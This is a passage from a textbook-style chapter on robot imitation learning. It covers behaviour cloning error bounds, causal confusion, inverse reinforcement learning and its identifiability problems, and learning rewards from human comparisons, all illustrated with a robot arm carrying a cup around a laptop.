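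DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. In the cup task, a person would have to keep choosing the right motion, ten times a second, while watching the arm head for the laptop instead. One 60-step attempt in each of 20 rounds would require 1,200 such choices. The expert in the Mario game was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could supply the right actions automatically. De Haan and colleagues point out that some situations are too dangerous to put a human driver in just to see how they would react. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds, which avoids the least useful states. Many robot developers instead let people take over during deployment, which feels more natural than labelling the robot's motion.

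### Can cloning avoid this growth?

The εT² bound long served as the main theoretical argument for asking experts again. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do much better. The older argument starts with the error rate at each step and multiplies it up. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. With log loss and n demonstrations, this leads to

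lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the most reward an attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. If only success is rewarded, R is 1 and the length of the task does not appear in the bound. If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so the loss grows with T rather than T².

The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. It also assumes that the policy uses the same network at every step, because with a separate network for each step, log |Π| grows with T. Finally, it assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. If the expert's actions vary, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Under these assumptions, DAgger can't generally improve on cloning.

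The argument fails when actions are continuous. A joint speed can take any value, so a cloned policy will almost never output exactly the recorded one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes how a policy's average error can be tiny even though it differs slightly from the expert at nearly every step.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that these tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. In their worst case, the error over T steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections when something pushes them off course, so any correction the policy learns makes the error worse in one of them. In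 an unstable system, the factor can be 2^T, and no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid it.

The result for stable systems applies to policies that are smooth, choose one action at a time from the current state, and don't vary their randomness with the state. Action chunks and diffusion policies can both avoid the exponential growth in error. Plain cloning also avoids it if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. The exponential growth is a worst case, and when Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the loss didn't grow with the length of the task.

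Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks of actions keep errors from growing exponentially if the robot is stable while it carries out a fixed sequence of commands. They argue that this holds when the policy outputs positions, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards them. For less stable systems, they suggest adding small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings show how to recover from deviations. In simulated running tasks, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert.

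Real policies may not meet the stability condition. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a robot's actions and found that the errors didn't consistently shrink, whether the robot finished its current chunk or the policy chose new actions in response. Goyal concludes that developers should train policies to recover from disturbances rather than expect ordinary imitation to produce this ability.

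Human demonstrators also make mistakes, which is a reason to query them again. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who sometimes takes a random wrong action. When the expert makes more than about one such error per attempt, the number of demonstrations needed to match the expert's error-free performance grows exponentially with T. If the policy can query the same error-prone expert about the states it visits, the number grows only polynomially. Their experiments used arithmetic and language models, so the evidence for robots is indirect.

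A robot may also be unable to copy the expert exactly, for instance because the person senses something that it can't. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that queries can help here too, if the robot uses them to learn how good each action is. It then doesn't have to reproduce arbitrary choices between equally good actions. In the paper's simulations, this approach improved most on cloning and DAgger when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

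### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict the expert's actions well by relying on something that accompanies them instead of what causes them. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal confusion* and give the example of a car that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, this light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on and ignores the pedestrian in front of the car. When the policy drives the car itself, it doesn't brake, because the light only comes on once braking has started. A policy trained on images without the dashboard drives better.

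Information about the past often has the same effect. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in a realistic video game, one of which also received the car's recent positions as input. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it drove less far on average (145 units, compared with 269) and had more collisions (6.5, compared with 3.4). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls one common form of this the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat its previous action because people's actions usually change little from one moment to the next.

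*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists similar failures in current robots. Some policies tie their actions to the camera angle, and many VLAs barely respond when the wording of the instruction changes. Researchers have fixed individual cases, but no one has shown that any of these fixes works on the others. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the misleading cue would predict the actions in the new recordings too.

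Finding the real cause requires changing the cue. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with different parts of its input hidden. They then either asked an expert about the states where these versions of the network disagreed most, or ran the versions and kept the one that earned the most reward. Asking the expert took far fewer queries than DAgger. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied the starting state to work out which inputs to hide, without querying an expert or using a reward. They tested this only on two simple control problems.

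Causal confusion can also distort preferences. If a careful operator records all the detours in the evening, with a desk lamp on, and a hasty one records the direct routes in the morning, the policy could learn to detour around the laptop only when the lamp is on.

### What cloning learns about preferences

Cloning is good at reproducing the way demonstrators perform a task. If the cup stays level and well away from the laptop in every demonstration, the policy can learn to keep it that way without anyone writing a rule. Li and colleagues raised their preference score to 85% in familiar scenes this way. But cloning also reproduces unwanted behaviour, such as the idle periods at the start of Cowling's recordings.

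The theory has the same limit, because Foster and colleagues' bound compares the policy with the demonstrator, who doesn't have to be good at the task. Even a policy that copied the students in Basu and colleagues' study perfectly would have driven in a style many of them didn't prefer.

When demonstrators disagree, cloning provides no way to choose between them. A policy trained with squared error, without any input that distinguishes the two laptop owners, will learn the 30-centimetre average, which suits neither. A policy that samples its actions may instead produce 20 and 40 centimetres equally often, so each owner gets the wrong distance half the time. Adding the operator's identity as an input can keep the two styles separate, but somebody still has to decide which one a new user would like.

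Above all, a cloned policy doesn't represent why the person acted as they did. It may learn the detour without learning that the laptop was the reason for it. If the owner closes the lid and no longer minds the cup passing over it, the policy has no weight w_l to lower. If a box blocks the detour, the policy has no basis for choosing whether to wait, squeeze past or cross the laptop, unless the demonstrations include a similar situation.

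### How the faults appear in a test run

The error on held-out recordings doesn't reliably reveal these problems. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, this error fell throughout training while the error in actual runs rose. Pan and colleagues found that it didn't predict which of their policies would succeed. Developers have to run the policy and look for specific signs of these problems.

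| Fault | What happens in the run | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The arm heads between two demonstrated routes | Draw its path over the recorded ones |
| Badly copied pauses | The arm freezes or skips a wait | Compare waiting times with the recordings |
| Compounding error | The attempt starts well, then drifts | Start the arm slightly off the usual path |
| Causal confusion | An irrelevant detail changes the behaviour, or a relevant one doesn't | Change the lamp, camera angle or instruction separately |
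| Mixed demonstrators | The manner varies between attempts or falls between two people's styles | Repeat one scene and compare it with each operator's recordings |
| No account of why | The arm follows the old detour after the laptop has moved | Move only the laptop |

Compounding error and causal confusion are easy to mistake for each other, since in both cases the policy predicts the recorded actions well but fails when it runs. Changing the suspected cue before the arm moves helps tell them apart, because no errors have built up yet. If the cue is a lamp, for example, and switching it off changes the first chunk of actions, the policy is using the lamp. If the first chunk stays the same and the arm only goes wrong later, compounding error is more likely, and demonstrations of how to recover should help.

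## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

If a robot could infer why the demonstrator went around the laptop, it could work out what to do when a box blocks the detour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) aims to infer this reason by searching for a reward that would explain the demonstrations.

The problem is older than robot learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to a question Kalman asked in 1964 about recovering the cost function behind an optimal controller. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s because they wanted to predict what people would do after conditions changed. Past behaviour is a poor guide to that unless one also knows what people were trying to achieve.

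A reward may carry over to a different robot, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. An arm with six joints can't replay the joint speeds of an arm with seven, but a penalty for passing over the laptop applies to both. Each robot still has to work out which movements score well under the reward, either by planning with a model of its surroundings or by practising.

### From behaviour to reward

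*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. In every state s, the demonstrated action a* must then be at least as good as any alternative a:

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a)

Here Q is the total reward from taking an action and then continuing as the demonstrator would. The detour scores −6w_t and the direct route scores −4w_t − w_l, so if someone always takes the detour, the condition becomes w_l ≥ 2w_t. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it, including w_t = w_l = 0, which makes every route optimal.

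Ng and Russell choose the reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. For the cup, the margin is w_l − 2w_t. If both weights must lie between 0 and 1, the margin is largest at w_l = 1 and w_t = 0. The robot would then put no penalty on delay and accept an hour-long detour.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), showed that a robot can imitate well without finding the right weights. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which for the cup are seconds and crossings. Write μ for the average feature totals of an attempt. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the key step. If the robot's totals differ from the person's by at most ε altogether, and no weight is larger than 1, then

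|w·μ(robot) − w·μ(person)| ≤ ε

A person who takes the detour in 9 of 10 attempts averages 5.8 seconds and 0.1 crossings. A robot that does the same earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. If the robot takes the detour in only 8 of 10 attempts, it averages 5.6 seconds and 0.2 crossings, and its average reward is at most 0.3 lower than the person's.

The method repeatedly looks for weights under which the person clearly outperforms every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. Abbeel and Ng showed that this ends after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs close to the person, even if the method never finds the person's reward. That is enough for a robot that stays at the same desk, but at another desk the person's totals would be different, and nobody has recorded them.

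Many mixtures of routes can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly while still matching the totals. It takes a familiar form:

P(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / Z

This is the noisy choice model with β = 1, applied to every trajectory the person could have produced. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all of them. The method then adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible:

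1. With R = w·f, where f holds a trajectory's features, the log probability of a demonstration is w·f − log Z.
2. A small change in w changes the first term in proportion to the demonstrated features.
3. The same change alters log Z in proportion to the average features that the model currently expects.
4. The gradient, averaged over the demonstrations, is therefore demonstrated features − expected features.

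With starting weights w_t = w_l = 1, the model gives the detour a probability of 0.27, which means 0.73 crossings and 4.5 seconds on average. The person actually averaged 0.1 crossings and 5.8 seconds. The model predicts too many crossings and too little time, so training raises w_l and lowers w_t until the averages match. For each update, the robot must recompute how someone with the current weights would behave, which takes up most of the computation. Ziebart later extended the method to settings where actions have uncertain effects, using a variant called *causal entropy*.

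Instead of returning one reward, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), compute a probability for every candidate:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The last factor, the *prior*, represents what the designer believed before seeing the demonstrations, such as that few people enjoy waiting. A robot with this distribution can detect when the candidate rewards favour different next actions.

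Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, does without hand-picked features. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the robot's states and actions from the demonstrator's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. Methods in this family look for a reward r that maximizes

(average r of the demonstrator) − (average r of the best policy for r)

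If training succeeds, the robot behaves like the demonstrator and the discriminator can no longer distinguish their behaviour. The discriminator's output is then the same everywhere, so it can't guide the robot in another room. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later variant, restructures the discriminator so that training produces a reusable reward.

| Method | What it looks for | Usable reward at the end? |
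|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | A reward under which the demonstrations are optimal by a wide margin | Yes, but the margin rule picks it |
| Abbeel and Ng | A policy with the demonstrator's feature totals | Not reliably |
| Maximum entropy | Weights that make the demonstrations most probable | Yes, if the data fix the weights |
| Bayesian | A probability for each possible reward | Yes, with its uncertainty |
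| GAIL | A policy that the discriminator can't tell from the demonstrator | No |

### Two explanations for one detour

Maximum entropy training on the cup stops when the model expects the detour 9 times in 10. Under the noisy choice model, the odds of the detour are exp(w_l − 2w_t), so the weights must satisfy

w_l − 2w_t = ln 9 = 2.20

This is one equation with two unknowns, so (w_t, w_l) = (1, 4.20) and (0.1, 2.40) both fit. The first pair describes someone who dislikes both waiting and crossings, and the second describes someone who hardly minds waiting, but the two people behave identically at this desk.

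If the robot moves to a wider desk where the detour takes 6 extra seconds, the odds of taking it become exp(w_l − 6w_t). The probability of a detour is then 0.14 under the first pair of weights and 0.86 under the second. The robot would mostly carry coffee over the laptop with the first pair and mostly avoid it with the second, although both pairs fit the ten demonstrations perfectly.

The weights that training finds can depend on where it starts. Each update lowers w_t by twice as much as it raises w_l, so training that starts at (1, 1) stops at about (−0.28, 1.64). A negative w_t would mean that the person enjoys waiting. A designer could forbid negative weights, but the equation would still have infinitely many solutions.

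More demonstrations at the first desk wouldn't show which pair is right, because they would still give only one equation. They would make the figure of 9 in 10 more precise, since with ten attempts the person's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A Bayesian robot that initially considered the two pairs equally likely would still do so after the demonstrations. At the wider desk it would put the chance of a detour at 50%, which is a good reason to ask before moving.

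*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from two simpler ones. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, and multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In the cup example, the noisy choice model removes the first ambiguity, because someone with a constant reward would choose each route half the time. It removes the second only if the robot knows β.

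Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains ambiguous when a robot knows a person's policy perfectly, including how random it is. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is a reward that produces the same policy:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here λ sets how random the person's choices are, and γ is the *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less. v is free because the policy contains fewer independent numbers than the reward. If a desk has 100 positions and the arm can make 5 moves from each, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The probabilities of the 5 moves must add up to 1, so the policy has only 4 independent numbers per position, or 400 in total. That leaves 100 numbers that can be chosen freely, which are the values of v, one for each position.

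v can contain bonuses that cancel out. For example, a reward might add 5 points for the move that brings the cup beside the laptop and subtract 5 for the move that takes it away again. Without discounting, this detour adds nothing to the total, so the robot can't detect the bonus from the person's choices. But if the robot applies the points to its own moves, and a slippery desk changes where those moves end, the bonuses may no longer cancel. The robot might then hover beside the laptop to collect points that the person never cared about.

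Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will use the reward for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups all the rewards that a learning method could arrive at with unlimited data, and checks whether an application can tolerate the differences between them. The ambiguity about the detour is harmless at the original desk, where both explanations lead to the same behaviour, but not at the wider desk, where they lead to different behaviour.

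### Demonstrations in different scenes

Demonstrations at the wider desk can also provide the missing equation. If the same person takes the detour there half the time, then w_l − 6w_t = 0. Together with the first equation, this gives w_t = 0.55 and w_l = 3.30, which means the person would wait about six seconds to avoid one crossing.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. A robot can recover the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour, if it observes behaviour driven by the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or from two people who share the reward but discount the future differently. The proof assumes that the robot knows both policies exactly, how random they are, and what each action leads to.

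The two environments have to differ substantially. If the second desk made the detour only 2.1 seconds longer, the two equations would be nearly the same. An error of 0.1 in the difference between their right-hand sides, which a few unusual attempts could cause, would change w_t by 1. With the 6-second desk, the same error changes w_t by 0.025.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. It picks the available environment that it estimates would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The researchers tested this on sets of 100 random mazes with the same three goals. Choosing the maze each time worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through all the mazes did with 100.

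The learner often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. There the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. In the cup example, a developer might learn something from a desk where both routes cross a laptop, because any difference in how often the person takes each route must come from something other than the laptop.

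A second experiment shows how much the advantage of IRL over copying depends on variety in the training data. Villin and colleagues gave several methods 100 demonstrations each and tested them in 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the reward lost in the worst of these environments, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set.

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
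|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, cycling through the environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did worse than behaviour cloning. The inferred reward fitted that environment, but part of it was arbitrary, and in a new environment the policy optimised for the arbitrary part too. When the environments were evenly varied, cycling through them worked almost as well as choosing which to use. These were small simulated problems with at most 49 states, and the expert followed the assumed choice model exactly. For any dataset recorded on a single desk, the results still weaken the usual argument for IRL, which is that a reward transfers to new environments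 where copied actions don't.

Even a well-chosen set of environments leaves gaps in what demonstrations can show. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for new environments includes an error term that no number of demonstrations can shrink. This term accounts for anything that matters in the new environment but never affected behaviour in the old ones. For example, if nobody sat near any of the desks during the demonstrations, the data can't show how much room the arm should leave a person.

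Other kinds of data can supply some of this missing information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward would leave the data unaffected, for several kinds of data including comparisons between trajectories. When different changes leave two kinds of data unaffected, combining them can rule out rewards that either would allow alone. A developer who can't rearrange the desk could instead ask the person to compare two suitable routes.

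### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot has the right model of how the person chooses. Real demonstrators work with clumsy controls and have habits and false beliefs. The studies of drivers and arm users described earlier found that people often demonstrate something other than what they prefer. An IRL method that models all errors as random will treat a consistent mistake as a preference.

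Some mistakes in the model do little harm. If the robot assumes β = 1 but the person chooses with β = 2, it infers both weights at twice their true size. Their ratio is still right, so the robot correctly estimates how many seconds the person would wait to avoid a crossing.

A false belief distorts the inferred reward more. Suppose the person with weights 0.55 and 3.30 thinks the detour at the wider desk adds only 3 seconds when it adds 6. They take it with probability 0.84 instead of 0.50. If the robot assumes they knew the true time, it infers w_t = 0.14 and w_l = 2.48, and concludes that they would wait 18 seconds, rather than 6, to avoid a crossing.

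Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how far a demonstrator can depart from three standard models of behaviour (perfect optimality, noisy choice and causal entropy) before the inferred reward goes wrong. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also measures the size of the resulting errors and suggests that very mild departures can produce very large errors. It argues that better models of behaviour are possible but that an error-free model is unrealistic.

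The obvious response is to learn the person's mistakes along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward R plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour:

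- The person minds crossings and usually chooses what they prefer.
- They like crossings and usually choose the opposite of what they prefer.
- They have no preference and take the detour out of habit.

The formula for noisy choice also allows the second explanation. It depends only on β × R, so reversing the signs of β and both weights leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because reversing the signs adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and "this person simply does these things" is short as well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observing more behaviour can't supply them.

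This result rules out inferring a reward without assumptions, which no working robot attempts. Assuming that β is positive, which few people would dispute, excludes the person who reliably does the opposite of what they want. The hard cases are less extreme, such as an operator who carries the cup slowly and may or may not like slow motion. No general principle of rationality will settle whether they do, so the developer has to run a test or ask the operator.

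Researchers have also tried to learn the mistakes people make, using modest assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate the planning of simulated people with known biases. Their method could infer the reward better than one that assumed the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. They recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

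Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small errors in a model of the person, if chosen to do the most harm, can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But under conditions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Improving the model then reliably improves the reward, even if the model is never perfect.

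These results support checking an inferred reward in scenes that would reveal the demonstrator's likely mistakes. For example, if someone takes a detour to avoid a crossing, a visible clock will change their behaviour if they misjudged the detour's length, but not if they hate crossings.

### Preferences in the state of a room

A robot may be able to learn about people's preferences before anyone demonstrates anything. If it enters a room where people have lived for months and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor, it can infer that they have probably been walking around the vase to avoid breaking it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

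Their method treats the room as the last frame of a long demonstration whose earlier frames are missing. For each candidate reward, it considers all the ways people with that reward might have behaved, and adds up the probability of those that end in the observed state:

P(state | R) = sum of P(past trajectory | R) over all pasts that end in that state

Suppose a robot finds a clean laptop on a desk, and people carried drinks across the desk 20 times before the robot arrived. If they cared about the laptop, they always went around it, so it is certainly clean. If they didn't care, they always went over it, with a 5% chance of a visible spill each time, so it would still be clean with probability 0.95^20 = 0.36. A robot that started with even odds should now believe with probability 0.74 that they cared. After two trips, that probability would be only 0.53.

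In small simulated grid worlds, Shah and colleagues gave a robot an incomplete reward, such as one for reaching the far side of a room. The robot combined this reward with what it inferred from the state of the room, and learned to walk around a vase that no one had mentioned. The method could also infer some preferences about how people arrange things.

The inference works only where people's preferences would have affected the state of the room. A vase in a corner that nobody passes would be intact whether or not people cared about it. The robot also needs to know roughly how long people have been there and how their actions change the room. An untidy desk, for example, may reflect lack of time more than a liking for clutter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-built model of the world with neural networks, and simulated robots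 could then reproduce a movement skill from a single snapshot of it. Both studies used simulations, which are far simpler than a lived-in room.

### Robots and vehicles in 2025 and 2026

IRL fits off-road driving well because a planner can use the learned reward immediately. For *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) recorded about four hours of expert driving in a full-scale all-terrain vehicle. From camera and laser data, a network predicts a map that assigns a penalty to every 40-centimetre square around the vehicle. During training, a planner finds the best path on the current map. The penalty is then raised for squares that only the planner visited and lowered for squares that only the expert visited. This update is the maximum entropy gradient, with visits to squares as the features.

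Triest and colleagues compared the planned paths with the expert's in recorded data. At the main site, the average deviation was 1.39 with the learned map and 1.46 with a hand-designed cost formula whose coefficients they had also tuned with IRL. At a second site, the deviation was 1.40 with both. Learning the whole cost function therefore helped only at the main site.

The vehicle also drove a 1.4-kilometre course in snow. The safety driver intervened once with the hand-designed formula, twice with the basic learned map, once with a learned map that accounted for uncertainty in its estimates, and four times with a simpler learned model that didn't fill in hidden parts of the terrain. The paper reports 80% fewer navigation errors, but there were so few interventions that one unlucky encounter could change the ranking.

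The training drives included no traffic cones. When the vehicle met a row of them on the trail, the basic learned map gave them too low a cost, and the vehicle planned a path straight through them. The more cautious version predicts a range of costs for each square and gives extra weight to the highest ones. With this version, the vehicle drove around the cones through the grass. This resolves some of the ambiguity above in practice, because the vehicle assumes a high cost where the demonstrations don't settle it.

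Other vehicle projects differ mainly in the inputs they give the planner. Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Trailblazer*, combine vehicle sensor data with satellite images to learn cost maps for longer routes. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses recordings of a human driver's controls, along with laser and radar maps of the surroundings, to learn how the driver handles a changing scene.

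On robot arms, IRL has long been impractical because the robot has to practise while its reward is still changing. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPAIL2, an adversarial method fast enough for a physical arm. It uses what happened in the demonstrations, but not the operator's actions, to learn a reward that is high for demonstrated changes in the scene and low for changes the robot makes. It also learns to predict the results of actions, so the arm can compare possible plans before moving.

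The arm learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, without earlier training. The table gives success rates over three training runs. Han and colleagues chose the best saved version after seeing the success rates, so the last version is a better guide to what a developer would get without testing the saved versions.

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, last version | Behaviour cloning |
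|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

The last version performed much better than cloning on one task, equally well on another and worse on the third. Early in training, the arm would miss the object and continue the demonstrated motion, much as a cloned policy does. After about ten minutes, practice had taught it to try the grasp again, which copying couldn't. A person still had to reset the objects between attempts, and the arm was safe only because its workspace was restricted.

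Han and colleagues also had the arm place the object in the opposite direction, starting from the networks it had already trained. Its best version reached 94%, compared with 53% when it trained from scratch, but the final versions scored similarly, at 47% and 43%. The arm kept training its reward on the new task, so this experiment doesn't show that a reward works on a new task without further training.

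Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, did test that, using a method they contrast with IRL. A language model writes a short program that scores progress from the movements of the gripper and objects, and an optimizer tunes the program's numbers to five demonstrations. The team then reused one such reward, unchanged, to train an arm to open a box in new conditions. After 30 minutes of practice in each condition, the arm succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 attempts with the box in two new positions, 15 with the camera turned by almost 45 degrees, and 17 and 18 with two unfamiliar boxes. When rewarded only for success, it never opened the box in any of these conditions.

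This reward transfers well partly because it expresses so little. It measures how far the task has progressed, and Xu and colleagues add it to the success signal in a form that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged:

new reward = success reward + γ × progress(next state) − progress(current state)

These are the same cancelling bonuses that make rewards ambiguous in Cao and colleagues' analysis, but here they are used deliberately to guide the arm without changing its goal. Because the bonuses cancel, the progress score also can't add a preference about how the arm does the task. Both routes to the cup succeed and discounting favours the earlier success, so the best behaviour would still be the 4-second route over the laptop, even if all five demonstrations had gone around the laptop.

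## Asking people to compare robot behaviours

A progress score doesn't measure whether people mind a robot arm carrying coffee over a laptop. The laptop's owner can show their preference by watching the arm take one route over the laptop and another around it, then picking one, without having to steer the arm. But a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration gives a whole trajectory. Much of the research on comparisons is therefore about how to learn more from each answer.

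### The procedure

Learning from comparisons repeats five steps:

1. Choose two trajectories from stored attempts, a simulator or the current policy.
2. Show them to a person, usually side by side.
3. Record which one the person prefers.
4. Fit the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. Stop, or return to step 1 if another answer would be worth the person's time.

Some developers now let a vision-language model make the choice instead of a person.

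Step 4 usually minimizes the log loss under the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −average of log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives a probability of 0.73 that the owner will pick the detour. If the owner picks the detour, the loss is 0.31. If they pick the direct route, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together.

When people can't decide between two behaviours, developers often discard the answer, although a tie can be informative. If the owner finds the 4-second crossing and the 6-second detour equally good, w_l must be close to 2w_t. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* adds an "About Equal" option and assumes people tend to overlook small differences in reward. With its standard setting, someone with weights of 1 and 3 would pick the detour with probability 0.50, the direct route with probability 0.12 and "About Equal"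 with probability 0.38.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Many pairs teach the robot almost nothing, because everybody would answer the same way or because the clips hardly differ. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the robot design its own questions. As in Bayesian IRL, the robot keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. For each question, it generates the two trajectories whose comparison it expects to rule out the most probability, a criterion called *volume removal*. In a driving simulator, this converged on the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories for them.

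Volume removal has an odd flaw. It favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, and nothing is harder to predict than a choice between two identical clips. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that such a question gets the best possible score, although the answer is worthless. The paper proposes choosing questions by *information gain* instead:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty left if the robot knew the weights

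The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty, so the robot looks for questions that it can't answer but the person easily can.

In the earlier example, the robot knows w_t = 1 and considers w_l = 3 and w_l = 1 equally likely. It could show a person one of three pairs of clips: the same clip twice, one trip by each route, or three trips in a row by each route. Three trips triple the difference in reward between the routes, so under the noisy choice model the person is more likely to choose the route with the higher reward.

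| Question | Chance of picking the detour if w_l = 3 | Chance if w_l = 1 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detour shown twice | 0.50 for either clip | 0.50 for either clip | 0 bits |
| One trip by each route | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 bits |
| Three trips by each route | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal rates all three questions equally because the robot would consider the possible answers to each equally likely. Information gain picks the three trips.

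Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also thought the motion learned from those questions matched their preferences better.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a threshold in bits for each question, based on, for example, how long it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question is worth more than its threshold. If the robot can only show one trip by each route, its first question is worth 0.16 bits. After the owner has picked the detour three times, the next question is worth only 0.03 bits. With a threshold of 0.05 bits per question, the robot would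 stop there.

This rule measures how much the robot learns about the weights, even when that information doesn't affect what it should do. Whether w_l is 30 or 60 makes no difference on a desk where the detour adds two seconds, but a robot could still ask questions to find out. The designer also has to put a person's time and bits of information on the same scale, and there is no obvious way to convert one to the other.

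Choosing good questions also takes computing time. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) choose several questions at once, which saves computation and lets people answer in parallel. However, the answer to one question can't inform the choice of others in the same batch.

### Starting from a demonstration

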